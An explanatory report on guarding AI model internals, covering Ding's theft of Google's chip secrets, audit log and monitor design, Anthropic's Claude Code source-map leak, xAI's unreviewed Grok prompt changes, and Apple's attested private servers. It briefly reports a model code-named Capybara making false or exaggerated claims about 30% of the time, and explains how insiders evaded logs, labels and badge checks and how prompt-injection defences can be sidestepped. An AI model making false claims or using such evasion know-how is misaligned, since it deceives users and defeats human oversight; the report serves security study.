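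Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding passed the files to anyone. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A more careful thief would presumably have evaded monitoring for longer.

### Chips more than models

The stolen secrets mostly concerned the equipment Google uses to train and run its models. They described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The files would not have given a rival a model's weights, its hidden instructions or its chain of thought. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of designing an AI supercomputer.

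The case still matters for model internals because stealing a secret training recipe would have involved much the same steps and left similar log entries. Ding opened documents his job allowed him to open, copied what he wanted and sent it to an account outside the company.

Access logs also don't record what an employee tells other people. In August 2022, the head of a Chinese start-up that had hired Ding asked him to tell its engineers about an internal Google resource. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge wasn't confidential after they left the job.

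### What Google recorded

According to the US Department of Justice, Google logged employees' activity on its network, including transfers to outside storage services. It also recorded when and where employees scanned their badges, the IP addresses they logged in from, and their two-factor authentication records. Automated tools and human analysts regularly examined this information for signs of malicious activity.

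According to the indictment, Ding's method of copying helped him avoid immediate detection. A new file doesn't necessarily carry the name or confidentiality label of the document it came from, so a program that searches for labelled documents may miss it. Counting uploads works regardless of names or labels. If Google had set an alert for 50 files sent to a personal account in one day, Ding would have triggered it on the first day. But if he had spread 1,255 documents evenly over his 346 days of uploading, he would have sent fewer than four a day, so a company also needs to track the running total.

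The badge records were accurate, but they didn't show who was holding the badge. Google's system raised an alert when someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account signed in from another. On three days in December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at his US office at his request. Investigators discovered this from camera footage at the end of the month.

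### A useful entry

Suppose Ruth has received approval to read the chain of thought behind the shop's wrong answer. Her company's audit log might record this:

| Field | Ruth's entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Ruth, on her own work laptop | Whether the account and device belong together |
| Tool | Trace viewer, read-only | Whether her job involves this tool |
| Object | Chain of thought, trace 48213 | Whether the trace belongs to the shop that complained |
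| Stated reason | Ticket 7719 | Whether the ticket exists and is still open |
| Volume | One trace, 40 kilobytes | Whether the amount fits the task |
| Destination | Her screen | Whether the data left the company's systems |

The entry also needs a time, so investigators can put events in order. Most fields are harmless by themselves, and reviewers learn more from combinations. Ruth may have good reason to open 129 traces in a week, or to upload a file such as a payslip to her own account. But if she uploads 129 traces to her own account, somebody should ask her about it.

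Volume and destination are the hardest fields to fill in. A debugging tool can record what it displayed to Ruth, but not whether she copied the text into another program. The company has to get that information from her laptop and the network, then match it with the tool's records. Without the match, an investigator can see that Ruth read a trace on Monday and uploaded a file called "notes" on Thursday, but can't connect the two.

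### Keeping the log out of reach

The engineers who build a debugging page often maintain its log as well. If a malicious engineer among them can delete entries, the log is worse than having none, because an investigator who trusts it will conclude that nothing happened.

Ruth's company can prevent this by having the debugging tool send each log entry to a separate system, run by a different team, before displaying any data. Engineers' tools can add entries but can't change or remove them, and if the log stops working, the debugging tool won't open sensitive records. The last rule is inconvenient during an outage, which is one reason companies keep break-glass access.

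The company can also make changes visible. For each entry, the logging system calculates a short code from the entry and the code before it:

code₂ = hash(code₁ + entry₂)

A hash works like the signature on Microsoft's storage link, but without a secret key. If someone alters an entry from May 2022, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The culprit could recalculate them all, so the company regularly stores the latest hash somewhere the log's administrators can't reach. The hashes reveal tampering, but the company needs a second copy of the log to recover the original entry.

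A company also has to keep its logs long enough. On 29 December 2023, Google could still find uploads from May 2022. With a 90-day retention limit, it would have found nothing from the main period of copying. A one-year limit would have preserved the uploads from 2023 but lost those from the first few months, when Ding uploaded nearly 600 documents, 55 of which prosecutors counted as trade secrets.

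### When the log holds secrets

A detailed audit log is itself worth stealing. If the trace viewer saves everything it displays so that investigators can later see exactly what Ruth saw, the log fills with chains of thought and hidden instructions. A company might remove raw traces from its debugging page and forget that the log still has copies.

Even a log without any content can reveal a lot. The object field contains the code names of unreleased models. The stated reasons may show which experiments failed, and the employees' names show who works on what, which would help a spy decide whom to approach. Questions typed into an internal AI tool can be just as informative, and prosecutors in the Alfozan case have cited some in court.

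Companies can reduce the danger by recording a trace's number, size and hash instead of its text. If a suspicious file turns up outside the company, investigators can check whether its hash matches one in the log. A retyped or edited copy would have a different hash, so this wouldn't have helped much against Ding's method. Also, if the company has already deleted trace 48213, investigators can establish that Ruth opened it but not what she learned.

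People who read the log need limits too. The company can give investigators access to one person's entries for one case, and record their searches in a separate log they don't control.

### Evidence and alarms

An investigator can search a log knowing whom to look for and roughly when. An alert has to pick the same person out of thousands without that information, and it can stop a leak only if it does so before the file leaves. Google's records worked well for investigation. Once staff knew about the Beijing presentation, they apparently found the old uploads within days.

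The alert in December 2023 came after Ding had uploaded the files. According to The Wire China, Google noticed 66 files, some with information about employees, and worried he might be planning to recruit colleagues for a new job. He told the investigator he wanted evidence of his own work. Google searched his older activity three weeks later, after the tip.

That search could have been routine, since searching one person's history takes little effort. It would probably have exposed the earlier uploads before the investigator closed the case. It might also have stopped Ding from downloading the trade secrets to his personal computer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* dates that download to less than two weeks before he resigned, which places it after the interview. By then, the files had been in his cloud account for at least seven months.

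To stop Ding's first upload, Google would have needed to block transfers from work laptops to personal storage. Blocking all of them is simple and needs no judgement about anyone's intentions, but staff lose a convenience and somebody has to handle exceptions. A system that blocks only suspicious transfers interferes less with ordinary work, but it has to identify them much more accurately.

### Thirty-one flags

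Leakers are rare, so even an accurate monitor mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a company has 3,000 developers and one of them is leaking secrets. Its monitor detects 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average it flags

1 × 0.9 = 0.9 leakers

and

2,999 × 0.01 ≈ 30 innocent developers.

That makes about 31 flags, of which roughly 3% (0.9 ÷ 30.9) are correct. If the monitor produces a new set of flags every month and each takes three hours to investigate, the company spends about 1,080 hours a year investigating innocent people, which is more than half a working year for one investigator.

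Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google labelled documents inconsistently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The indictment alleges that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose jobs related to them. Both sides had a stake in how secure Google seemed, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. The verdict means the jury found Google's measures reasonable, but measures that meet the legal standard can still give far too many people access for a monitor to watch them all.

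The same monitor does much better when fewer people can open the records:

| People with access, including one leaker | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 1,600 | 0.06% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 300 | 3 | 23% |
| 100 | 1 | 48% |
| 30 | 0.3 | 76% |

The restriction works even better if the leaker loses access, because that person can no longer open the records. But the table's figures for the smallest groups are probably too optimistic. The people who remain use the records every day, so their normal work looks more like a leak, and the monitor may wrongly flag more than 1% of them. Ding would probably have kept much of his access under a stricter rule, because his job covered the data centre systems.

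Better software can also help. Lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% for 3,000 developers reduces false alarms as much as limiting access to 300 of them, but research suggests this is difficult. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) tested a detection system on about 5,500 users at a real company, who produced about 5.5 million recorded actions a day. A separate team planted examples of malicious behaviour in the data. In the best result, the 50 days of individual activity that the system ranked most suspicious contained planted behaviour about 65 times as often as randomly selected days would.

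If one developer in 3,000 is a leaker, multiplying that probability by 65 still gives only about 2%, close to the 3% in the example. The comparison is rough because the study ranked days, while the example counts people. Planted cases may also be easier or harder to detect than real ones, and companies rarely have enough confirmed leakers to find out.

These numbers make the decision to close Ding's case easier to understand. An investigator who sees 31 flagged people will hear roughly 30 true explanations, so they can't treat everyone as a thief. A second piece of evidence helps a great deal. Suppose that 80% of flagged leakers have a history of large uploads to personal accounts, compared with 1% of flagged innocent people. The flagged people with such a history would include, on average, 0.72 leakers and 0.3 innocent developers, so about 70% would be leakers.

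### Watching the staff

Monitoring on this scale records much of what a company's developers do, although almost none of them are leaking anything. Many will resent it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence that monitoring improved workers' performance, and found that it was associated with somewhat more stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive. The studies covered performance monitoring, and staff may find security logs easier to accept, but only if they believe the company won't use the logs to judge their work.

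The risk to legitimate reporting is more serious. A researcher who suspects that a model is dangerous may open records from several projects, save copies and consult a lawyer or a regulator. In the log, this would look much like Ding's behaviour, with access to unusual files, a high volume of activity and transfers outside the company. A good leak detector would therefore also be good at finding people who are preparing a complaint about the company. Even if nobody is punished, it could discourage others, because staff who hear that security questioned a colleague about reading safety records may decide not to read them.

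Defenders of monitoring usually reply that the company can limit the log's purpose and have someone independent review its use. Security staff could use it to investigate leaks and stolen accounts, but not to assess performance or find out who spoke to a regulator. They would see a number instead of an employee's name until someone outside that employee's management line agreed the case deserved attention. The reviewer could also recognise a protected report and stop the investigation. A log can also help innocent staff by showing that they never opened a leaked file.

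This answers much of the objection, if staff trust the reviewer. But the company usually pays the reviewer, and employees can't easily check who has searched the log or why. Replacing names with numbers also works badly in small groups. If only four people can open a set of records, a security officer who knows the team can probably guess who number 2 is. Narrow access makes flags more accurate, but it also makes it harder to hide who has been flagged, so a company that restricts access tightly has to rely more on the reviewer's independence.

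## Checks before release: Anthropic's source map and xAI's prompt changes

Google's logs recorded Ding's copying but didn't stop it. A required review takes place before a change goes live. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published internal code, a problem that a quick look inside the finished package would have revealed. In 2025 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, said that someone had bypassed its review of changes to the hidden instructions for its chatbot, Grok.

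### A debugging file in a public package

Claude Code runs on its users' own computers, and they can download it from npm, a public registry of software packages. Version 2.1.88 contained a 59.8-megabyte debugging file that let anyone recover the program's original code, which was more than 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain start-up Solayer Labs, had announced the discovery on X by 4:23 a.m. New York time on 31 March, according to VentureBeat. Reports date the release to 30 or 31 March, perhaps because of time zones.

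Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, the company called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Anthropic withdrew the version, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that GitHub at first processed Anthropic's copyright notice against a network of about 8,100 repositories, and that Anthropic then reduced the request to one repository and 96 copies.

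An early version of Claude Code exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) says the 2026 leak was reportedly the third of its kind.

### How a source map works

Programmers write code for people to read, with descriptive names, comments and many separate files. Before a company publishes a program, a build tool joins the files and shortens everything it can. A line such as

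`function isReturnAllowed(daysSincePurchase, returnWindow) { return daysSincePurchase <= returnWindow; }`

might become

`function a(b,c){return b<=c}`

The computer gets the same result from both. But if the short version crashes, the error message may point to line 1, column 48,213, which is of little use to an engineer. Build tools therefore produce a source map, a file that matches each position in the short code to the original. It has four main parts:

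- `sources`, the names of the original files
- `names`, the original names of functions and variables
- `mappings`, an encoded table that links positions in the two versions
- `sourcesContent`, an optional copy of the original files' full text

A source map reveals names and structure from the original code. If it also contains the code itself, anyone who has the map can read that code, including the comments.

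Reports disagree about which kind of map Anthropic published. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) and InfoQ say that the map pointed to an archive of the code on Anthropic's own cloud storage. But Penligent, a security company, reports that some people who posted copies said they had rebuilt the code from the map itself. Both accounts could be true. If the archive was open to the public, someone probably made a second mistake, because that type of storage is private until a user turns on public access.

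The source map, a debugging file shipped with the program, also exposed features that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic's programmers mark unfinished and internal features with flags. When they build the public version, the build tool treats those flags as false and deletes the code behind them, according to *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight*, which counts 89 flags of one type.

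### What the leak revealed

Claude Code is a "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. The leaked files showed how the harness manages about 40 tools, asks for permission, stores memories and coordinates several agents. They also included features that Anthropic hadn't released, such as Kairos, an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is away. One small component searched users' messages for swear words and other signs of frustration. Scientific American describes this as a way to track whether users were happy with the product.

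The leaked files contained some internal details about Anthropic's models, including hidden instructions, code names and a few measurements. *Inside Claude Code* reports that version 8 of a model code-named Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. The files didn't include Claude's weights or training code. Claude Code only sends requests to the model, which runs on Anthropic's servers, so nobody could use the leaked files to run Claude independently.

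People disagreed about the harm. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that anyone who really wanted the code already had it, because the shortened program was public and its instructions were readable as ordinary text. Outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before. But the shortened program lacked the original comments, most of the names, and the deleted features. Exposing the plans for unreleased features therefore probably did more harm than exposing the working code, which a patient rival could have reconstructed.

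Attackers may also have benefited. Claude Code has defences against prompt injection, which is text that tricks a model into following an outsider's instructions. Another commenter pointed out that knowing where those defences apply makes it easier to find a way around them.

### How the file got through

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed the leak on a manual release step that should have been better automated (ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*). He said the team had improved the automation. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, attributed the leak to "process errors" related to the company's fast release cycle (NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*).

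Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, thought someone had taken a shortcut that bypassed the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, staff followed the release process and it failed to stop the file from going out.

Some outsiders blamed a bug in Bun, the tool Anthropic used to build the package, while others replied that the bug affects a part of Bun that Claude Code doesn't use. Checking the finished package would have revealed the source map whatever the cause. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* estimates that such a check takes about ten seconds.

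### Changes to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time one day in May 2025, somebody changed the hidden instructions for the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the answers returned to normal after a few hours.

xAI said that the change was unauthorised, that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that it broke the company's policies. VentureBeat printed the statement, which admits that the existing review process for such changes "was circumvented in this incident". xAI announced three remedies:

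- It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, with a record of changes, and let the public comment on them.
- It would add checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems miss.

Something similar had happened in February 2025, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed an employee for the change and said xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out (*xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*).

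Most of this account comes only from xAI, which had an obvious interest in describing the change as one employee's act. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that the company never explained how one person could change the instructions without anybody noticing.

Hidden instructions are unusually easy to misuse this way. Retraining a model takes a lot of computing power and usually involves many people, but one person can rewrite a paragraph of instructions in a minute and change every answer the service gives. Ruth can do this through a field on her debugging page.

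### A gate in six steps

Ruth's company now wants to offer shops a debugging page of their own, so that they can find an outdated returns policy without filing a complaint. The quickest way is to build it from the internal page's code. A working gate could have these steps:

1. **List whatever exposes internals.** The team goes through the page and records what each item would reveal, from the raw chain of thought to the safety filters' threshold. The list also includes by-products of the build, such as source maps.
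2. **Mark those features in the code.** Each panel on the list gets a label, such as `internal_only`, that software can read. A list in a separate document would soon be out of date.
3. **Switch them off by default.** The build tool leaves every marked panel out of the shops' version unless someone has approved it. It should treat a panel with no label as internal too, because a busy programmer may forget to add one.
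4. **Require an approver outside the team.** The team might want shops to see the chain of thought. Someone who doesn't answer for the launch date has to agree, after seeing exactly what a shop would see. This is multi-party approval applied to a release.
5. **Test the finished package.** Software opens the version that shops will receive and stops the release if it finds a forbidden file, an access key or the name of an unreleased model.
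6. **Set an end date for exceptions.** One shop may need to see raw tool calls for two weeks while it tracks down a fault. The panel then switches itself off, and an extension needs a new approval. Without that last rule, somebody could do what happened with Microsoft's storage link and add thirty years.

Step 5 would have caught the source map, a debugging file that the build produced separately from the program. Anthropic apparently had versions of steps 2 and 3, which worked on the program but couldn't protect that file.

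The test works better with a list of permitted files than with a list of forbidden ones. A rule against files ending in `.map` would have been enough in March 2026, but it would miss a renamed map or an archive left in the folder. With a list of permitted files, any file not on the list stops the release. npm supports such lists directly, and its command `npm pack --dry-run` shows what a package will contain before publication. Software should also search the permitted files for source maps, because a build tool can embed one in the program itself.

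Searches for forbidden words are easier to defeat. The leaked code included Buddy, an unreleased virtual pet. Its programmers had written the pet's species names as numeric character codes, apparently to get past a word search in Anthropic's own build. They presumably had a harmless reason, but a malicious programmer could use the same trick.

### Leaving no way round

An approver outside the team would probably have rejected both changes to Grok. xAI already had a review process in May, though, and the live service accepted a change that hadn't been through it. A rule that requires approval therefore isn't enough, and the live service itself has to refuse unapproved text. At Ruth's company this could work as follows:

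1. Ruth types new instructions into the field on her debugging page, which saves them as a proposal and leaves the live service alone.
2. A colleague with authority over the instructions reads the old and new text side by side and approves the change.
3. A release service signs the approved text with a secret key that no engineer can read.
4. Before the live servers load any instructions, they check the signature, and they keep the previous version if the text has changed since the approval.
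5. A separate program regularly compares the text in use with the last approved text, and alerts the security team if they differ.

An administrator who controls the servers could still turn off the signature check, so the company has to require the same approval for changes to the check. The comparison program should run on machines that this administrator doesn't control.

The design also lets engineers undo a change quickly. Every earlier version already has a valid signature, so an engineer who finds the service giving absurd answers at night can restore the previous day's text without a new approval. The round-the-clock monitoring that xAI added would help the engineer find out sooner, but it can catch a problem only after the service has started giving bad answers.

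Even a check that nobody can bypass will let through changes whose effects the reviewers don't foresee. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude Code to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and to write even less between steps. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

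In March, a separate bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated internal changes made the bug hard to reproduce, and many staff were using a different build from the public one. Anthropic now wants more employees to use the exact public build. It also promised broad tests for every change to Claude's instructions, tools that make those changes easier to review and audit, and gradual rollouts for the risky ones.

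### What the checks cost

Claude Code went from version 2.1.88 on about 30 March to 2.1.116 on 20 April. If Anthropic released every number in between, that is 28 new versions in three weeks. Suppose the test of the finished package takes ten seconds and a human approver takes four hours to respond:

| Check | Versions checked | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test of every package | 28 | under 5 minutes |
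| Outside approver for every version | 28 | 112 hours |
| Outside approver for one version in ten | about 3 | about 12 hours |

The automatic test takes almost no time, so speed is not a good reason to leave it out. Human approval of every version would be a serious burden for a team that releases more than once a day. To reduce that burden, software can use the marks from step 2 to send the approver only the versions that turn on a marked feature or change the hidden instructions.

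AI makes human review slow relative to coding. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* warns that once AI writes the code, the delays move to planning, testing, review and release, which still run at human speed. In an extreme case reported by Fortune (2026), the developer Jared Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun in six days. Nobody could read that much new code closely in a week. Cherny estimated that a human team would have needed about a year for the rewrite.

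Anthropic responded to the backlog by having Claude review code too. Its later test on the memory bug suggests that this can work, but that success depends on the model and the code it can access. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when researchers gave it all the relevant code repositories, while the older Opus 4.6 missed it. Restricting human or AI reviewers' access to code may therefore also make them worse at finding faults.

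Delaying a release can be a security risk. On the day of the source map leak, attackers separately published malicious versions of another npm package that Claude Code depends on. Anyone who installed or updated Claude Code during the about three hours those versions were available may have downloaded them. A developer facing such an attack needs to release a fix within hours. It can still run the automatic tests, which take seconds, and have an approver on call for the remaining checks.

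### Publishing instead of hiding

xAI's decision to publish Grok's instructions is the opposite of restricting access. Published text can't leak, and the company no longer has to decide which employees may read it. Outsiders can also spot a bad instruction that the company's own reviewers missed.

A company may not give up much by publishing its chatbot's hidden instructions. When xAI announced that it would publish Grok's, it and Anthropic were among the few major developers to do so, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. But users had already extracted other companies' instructions by tricking the chatbots into repeating them.

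Some developers also publish code. OpenAI deliberately releases parts of the harness for Codex, its rival to Claude Code. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* interprets this as a bet that OpenAI's advantage lies in its models, speed and customers. Anthropic seems to have valued its harness more, since it kept the code closed.

Publishing instructions does not prove that the live service uses them. heise online found no sign of the May change in the versions that xAI put on GitHub. Someone who can change the live text without review can also leave the public copy unchanged, so publication needs the signature check too.

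Some code also works only while it stays secret. The leaked Claude Code files included a feature that could add fake tools to the model's instructions, to spoil the data of rivals who record its traffic to train their own models. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés* (2026) reported in July that Claude Code had been adding invisible markers to certain requests since April, without mentioning it in the release notes. The markers identified users who connected through Chinese proxies or rival AI labs. If Anthropic had published either method, rivals would have known what to remove. But a researcher still found the markers within about three months, because Claude Code runs on computers that Anthropic doesn't control.

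Ruth's company could reasonably publish its own general instructions and keep the safety filters' threshold private, since anyone who knew the threshold could adjust a harmful request until it passed. The shop's instructions belong to the shop, which may not want competitors to read them. The company would still need the gate for everything it kept private, but its approvers would have fewer items to check.

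## Apple's servers without debugging access or general logs

Approvals, expiry dates and release checks still let somebody look at raw data when there is a good reason. Apple removed that option from the servers behind some of its AI features. *Private Cloud Compute*, an Apple design post from June 2024, describes these servers, which handle requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's engineers can't log in to one of them to see what a user asked, even during an outage.

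Apple built the system to protect users' personal data, not to keep models secret from its staff. But it is probably the most fully documented public example of a company taking debugging access away from its own engineers.

The servers have to read each request to answer it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment by a security firm, explains that methods for computing on encrypted data don't yet work at the scale of large language models. Ordinary maintenance could therefore expose requests. In Apple's examples, a troubleshooting session records thousands of them, and an administrator backing up a server during an outage accidentally copies personal data. Apple accepts that a company can design good rules for who gets emergency access, but considers it exceptionally hard to limit what those people do once they have it.

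### What the servers lack

Apple calls each server a node. Compared with an ordinary server, a node has several things missing:

- It has no remote shell, the command line that lets an administrator control a server from elsewhere.
- The production software leaves out the tools that engineers use for debugging, and nobody can switch on the developer mode that would support them.
- It has no general-purpose log. Only records whose format Apple specified and audited beforehand can leave the node.
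- It doesn't keep the request. The node deletes the user's data after it replies, and regularly recycles the memory that held it. At every restart it makes new encryption keys for its storage and forgets the old ones, so nobody can read anything left behind.

The logging rule is the least familiar of these. On most servers, programmers can write any text to the log, and when looking for a fault they might naturally include the question that failed. On a node, a record has only set fields, such as one for the response time and another for an error number, so it might have no field that could hold the question. Apple has published the source code of the filter that enforces this.

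Engineers can't add the missing tools later, because a node runs only code that Apple signed in advance and accepts no new code while it is running. Nodes have no access requests to approve, unlike systems such as OpenAI's AccessManager, where a tired approver can still grant one.

Engineers can still debug a copy of the server software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, introduced a version of the node software that anyone can run, modify and debug on a Mac with demonstration models. Apple's staff presumably have something similar, but they have to supply their own test request because the request that failed no longer exists.

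### How a phone checks a server

Users would have little reason to trust these omissions if Apple could quietly put a debugger back. Apple's answer is attestation, in which a machine proves which software it is running. In simplified form:

1. Apple finishes a new release of the node software and calculates its "measurements", which are hashes of all the code.
2. It adds the measurements to a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without others noticing.
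3. When a node starts, its security chip measures the software that the node loads.
4. The node sends these measurements to the user's phone, with a signature from a key that never leaves the chip. Apple certifies that key only after checking the hardware.
5. The phone checks the signature and looks for the same measurements in the public log.
6. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only nodes it has checked can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

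Suppose an Apple engineer adds a remote shell to one node. This changes the measurements of the node's code, so phones stop sending it requests and the engineer has no user data to read through the shell.

Apple could still add the shell to an official release. Phones would accept it, because attestation identifies a program without checking what it does. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) says that remote attestation in general certifies the exact code on a machine, whereas users want to know whether that code obeys a policy. Finding that out requires someone to read the software. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates are already available, so a bad release could perhaps run for weeks before outsiders could find the shell.

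Apple also makes it hard to pick out one person's requests. A separate company relays the traffic and hides the user's internet address, and each phone encrypts its request for only a small group of nodes. An insider who took over one node would get a small, roughly random share of requests.

### What outside researchers found

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software on Apple devices that communicates with the nodes. Each device holds a long-lived token, which proves that it may use the service, and a supply of one-time tokens for individual requests. The researchers altered these tokens on their own devices to see what the servers would accept:

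- They could use the same one-time token between two and five times.
- Tokens copied from a different Mac worked, even when the two kinds of token didn't belong together. Apple's documentation had described a check for this.
- The servers accepted a long-lived token with its signature blanked out, although Apple's published code includes a signature check.
- Each one-time token comes with a value that links it to the long-lived token. Anyone who had all three could tell which requests came from the same device, but Apple gives the full set only to the node that answers the request.

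The researchers didn't get access to other people's requests through any of these flaws. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the checks.

The missing signature check is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on the published code, because the live servers behaved differently from that code. A setting may have turned the check off. A 2026 contents list of Apple's security guide, on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' public documents, mentions settings that can change while a node is running. Apple has also released only part of its source code, so researchers can't compile it and confirm that it produces the program on the nodes. They have to study the finished program instead, which takes much longer to understand.

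Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that replies didn't depend on a user's earlier requests. This fits Apple's claim that nodes keep nothing, but it is fairly weak evidence, because a node could store a request without using it in later replies.

Apple still publishes outside auditors' reports on how it prepares its servers, most recently for a period ending in April 2026, and offers up to $1 million to people who report serious flaws.

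### Private Cloud Compute in 2026

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where the most demanding features run on Nvidia chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the core requirements are unchanged and devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. For parts that could leak user data, attestation depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor isn't enough. But *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out that users now have to trust more vendors, firmware and supply chains. Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer, so the first users of the new features presumably had less protection.

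Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that Apple says the new Siri never stores users' data. That is harder for an assistant that holds a conversation, because it needs the first question to understand the second. The contents list on ConductAtlas includes an agent with "bounded cross-request state", which suggests that nodes now keep some data between requests, within limits. The list also mentions "debug capabilities" designed with privacy in mind, so some ability to debug live nodes seems to remain, though far less than a remote shell would give.

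### Google's own system

Google launched a similar service for its phones in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says administrators can't reach user data even in a "break glass" emergency, which is stricter than the rules for most of Google's live services.

Google commissioned the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes the review, which took 100 person-days. Part of it concerned core dumps, copies of a program's memory that a server saves when the program crashes. Engineers value them because they record the program's state when it failed, but here they would also contain users' messages. Google had switched them off. To demonstrate this, its staff deliberately crashed three programs while the reviewers watched over a shared screen, and no dump appeared.

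The crash tool still showed developers the programs' error messages, which can contain user data if written carelessly. Google replied that its software redacts these messages. It tags any processing that involves user data, and the tag follows the data from one program to the next. When a tagged program writes to the log, the software removes all text except the words a programmer typed into the code. Google acknowledged that someone could deliberately get round this, change a setting or leave a bug in the redaction, but expected code review, audits and automated tests to catch such problems.

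Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google's design gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but not against Google as a whole, which builds the chips and controls the system that authorises each server. That may be enough to limit insiders. At launch, Google also published only hashes of its programs, whereas Apple publishes the programs themselves.

### Applying this to model internals

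Neither company presents its system as a way to keep model internals from staff, so the lessons here are inferences. Most clearly, if a server never stores the raw chain of thought, nobody can leak it from that server later. Leaving out the remote shell also removes a way for anyone to reach everything on the machine.

Attestation can also protect weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes early research on this with the security company Pattern Labs. Confidential inference means running a model so that its data stays encrypted except inside a machine that has proved what software it runs. In Anthropic's design, the weights stay encrypted until they reach a small program called a loader. A separate key server releases the decryption key only if the loader's machine proves that it is running reviewed code with its debugging features off. Engineers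 can change most of the surrounding software frequently because it never handles the unencrypted weights. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed.

The key server decides which servers to trust, as the user's phone does in Apple's system. The phone's owner has a reason to refuse a suspicious server, but a company that protects its own secrets this way is checking itself. If the engineers who want to debug the loader also run the key server, they can set it to accept their debugging version. A different team should run it, and Anthropic is also exploring key servers run by outside parties.

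Some of Apple's approach doesn't carry over:

- Researchers who train models have to inspect them. To find out why a model misreads shop policies, they may need hundreds of chains of thought and several checkpoints. Apple's engineers can run a service without reading people's messages, but nobody can improve a model's reasoning without reading any of it.
- Apple lets outsiders check its software by publishing it. An AI company that did the same with its serving software might give away some of the design it wanted to hide. It could publish hashes and let a few auditors read the code, but then everyone else has to trust the auditors.
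- Investigators lose evidence, such as the stored conversations that Anthropic searched after its biological weapons filters had been off. People investigating a model's safety may also need its raw reasoning.

Private servers also don't stop outsiders from studying a model through its answers. Dittmar and colleagues bypassed Apple's limits on which apps may use the service and asked the model thousands of test questions. They could get six long-lived tokens from one device, each good for about 1,000 requests. Two devices might therefore yield the roughly 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack, though a second limit sometimes blocked tokens much sooner.

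### What Ruth could still diagnose

A company doesn't have to choose between keeping every trace and keeping none. Suppose the shop's current policy gives buyers 30 days to return goods and promises a refund within 14 days of a return. The search tool fetched the right page, but the chain of thought shows that the model took the 14 from the sentence about refunds. Ruth's chance of discovering this depends on what the company keeps:

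| What the company keeps | What Ruth sees | What she can diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | Everything | The model confused two periods |
| A trace with all free text redacted | "Search returned [hidden]", with times | The search ran and found something |
| A summary by another model | "The model read the policy and gave a deadline" | The cause, if the summary happens to mention it |
| One full trace in 100 | Probably nothing from this conversation | The cause, if the fault is common |
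| Full traces for seven days | Everything, then nothing | The cause, if she hears in time |
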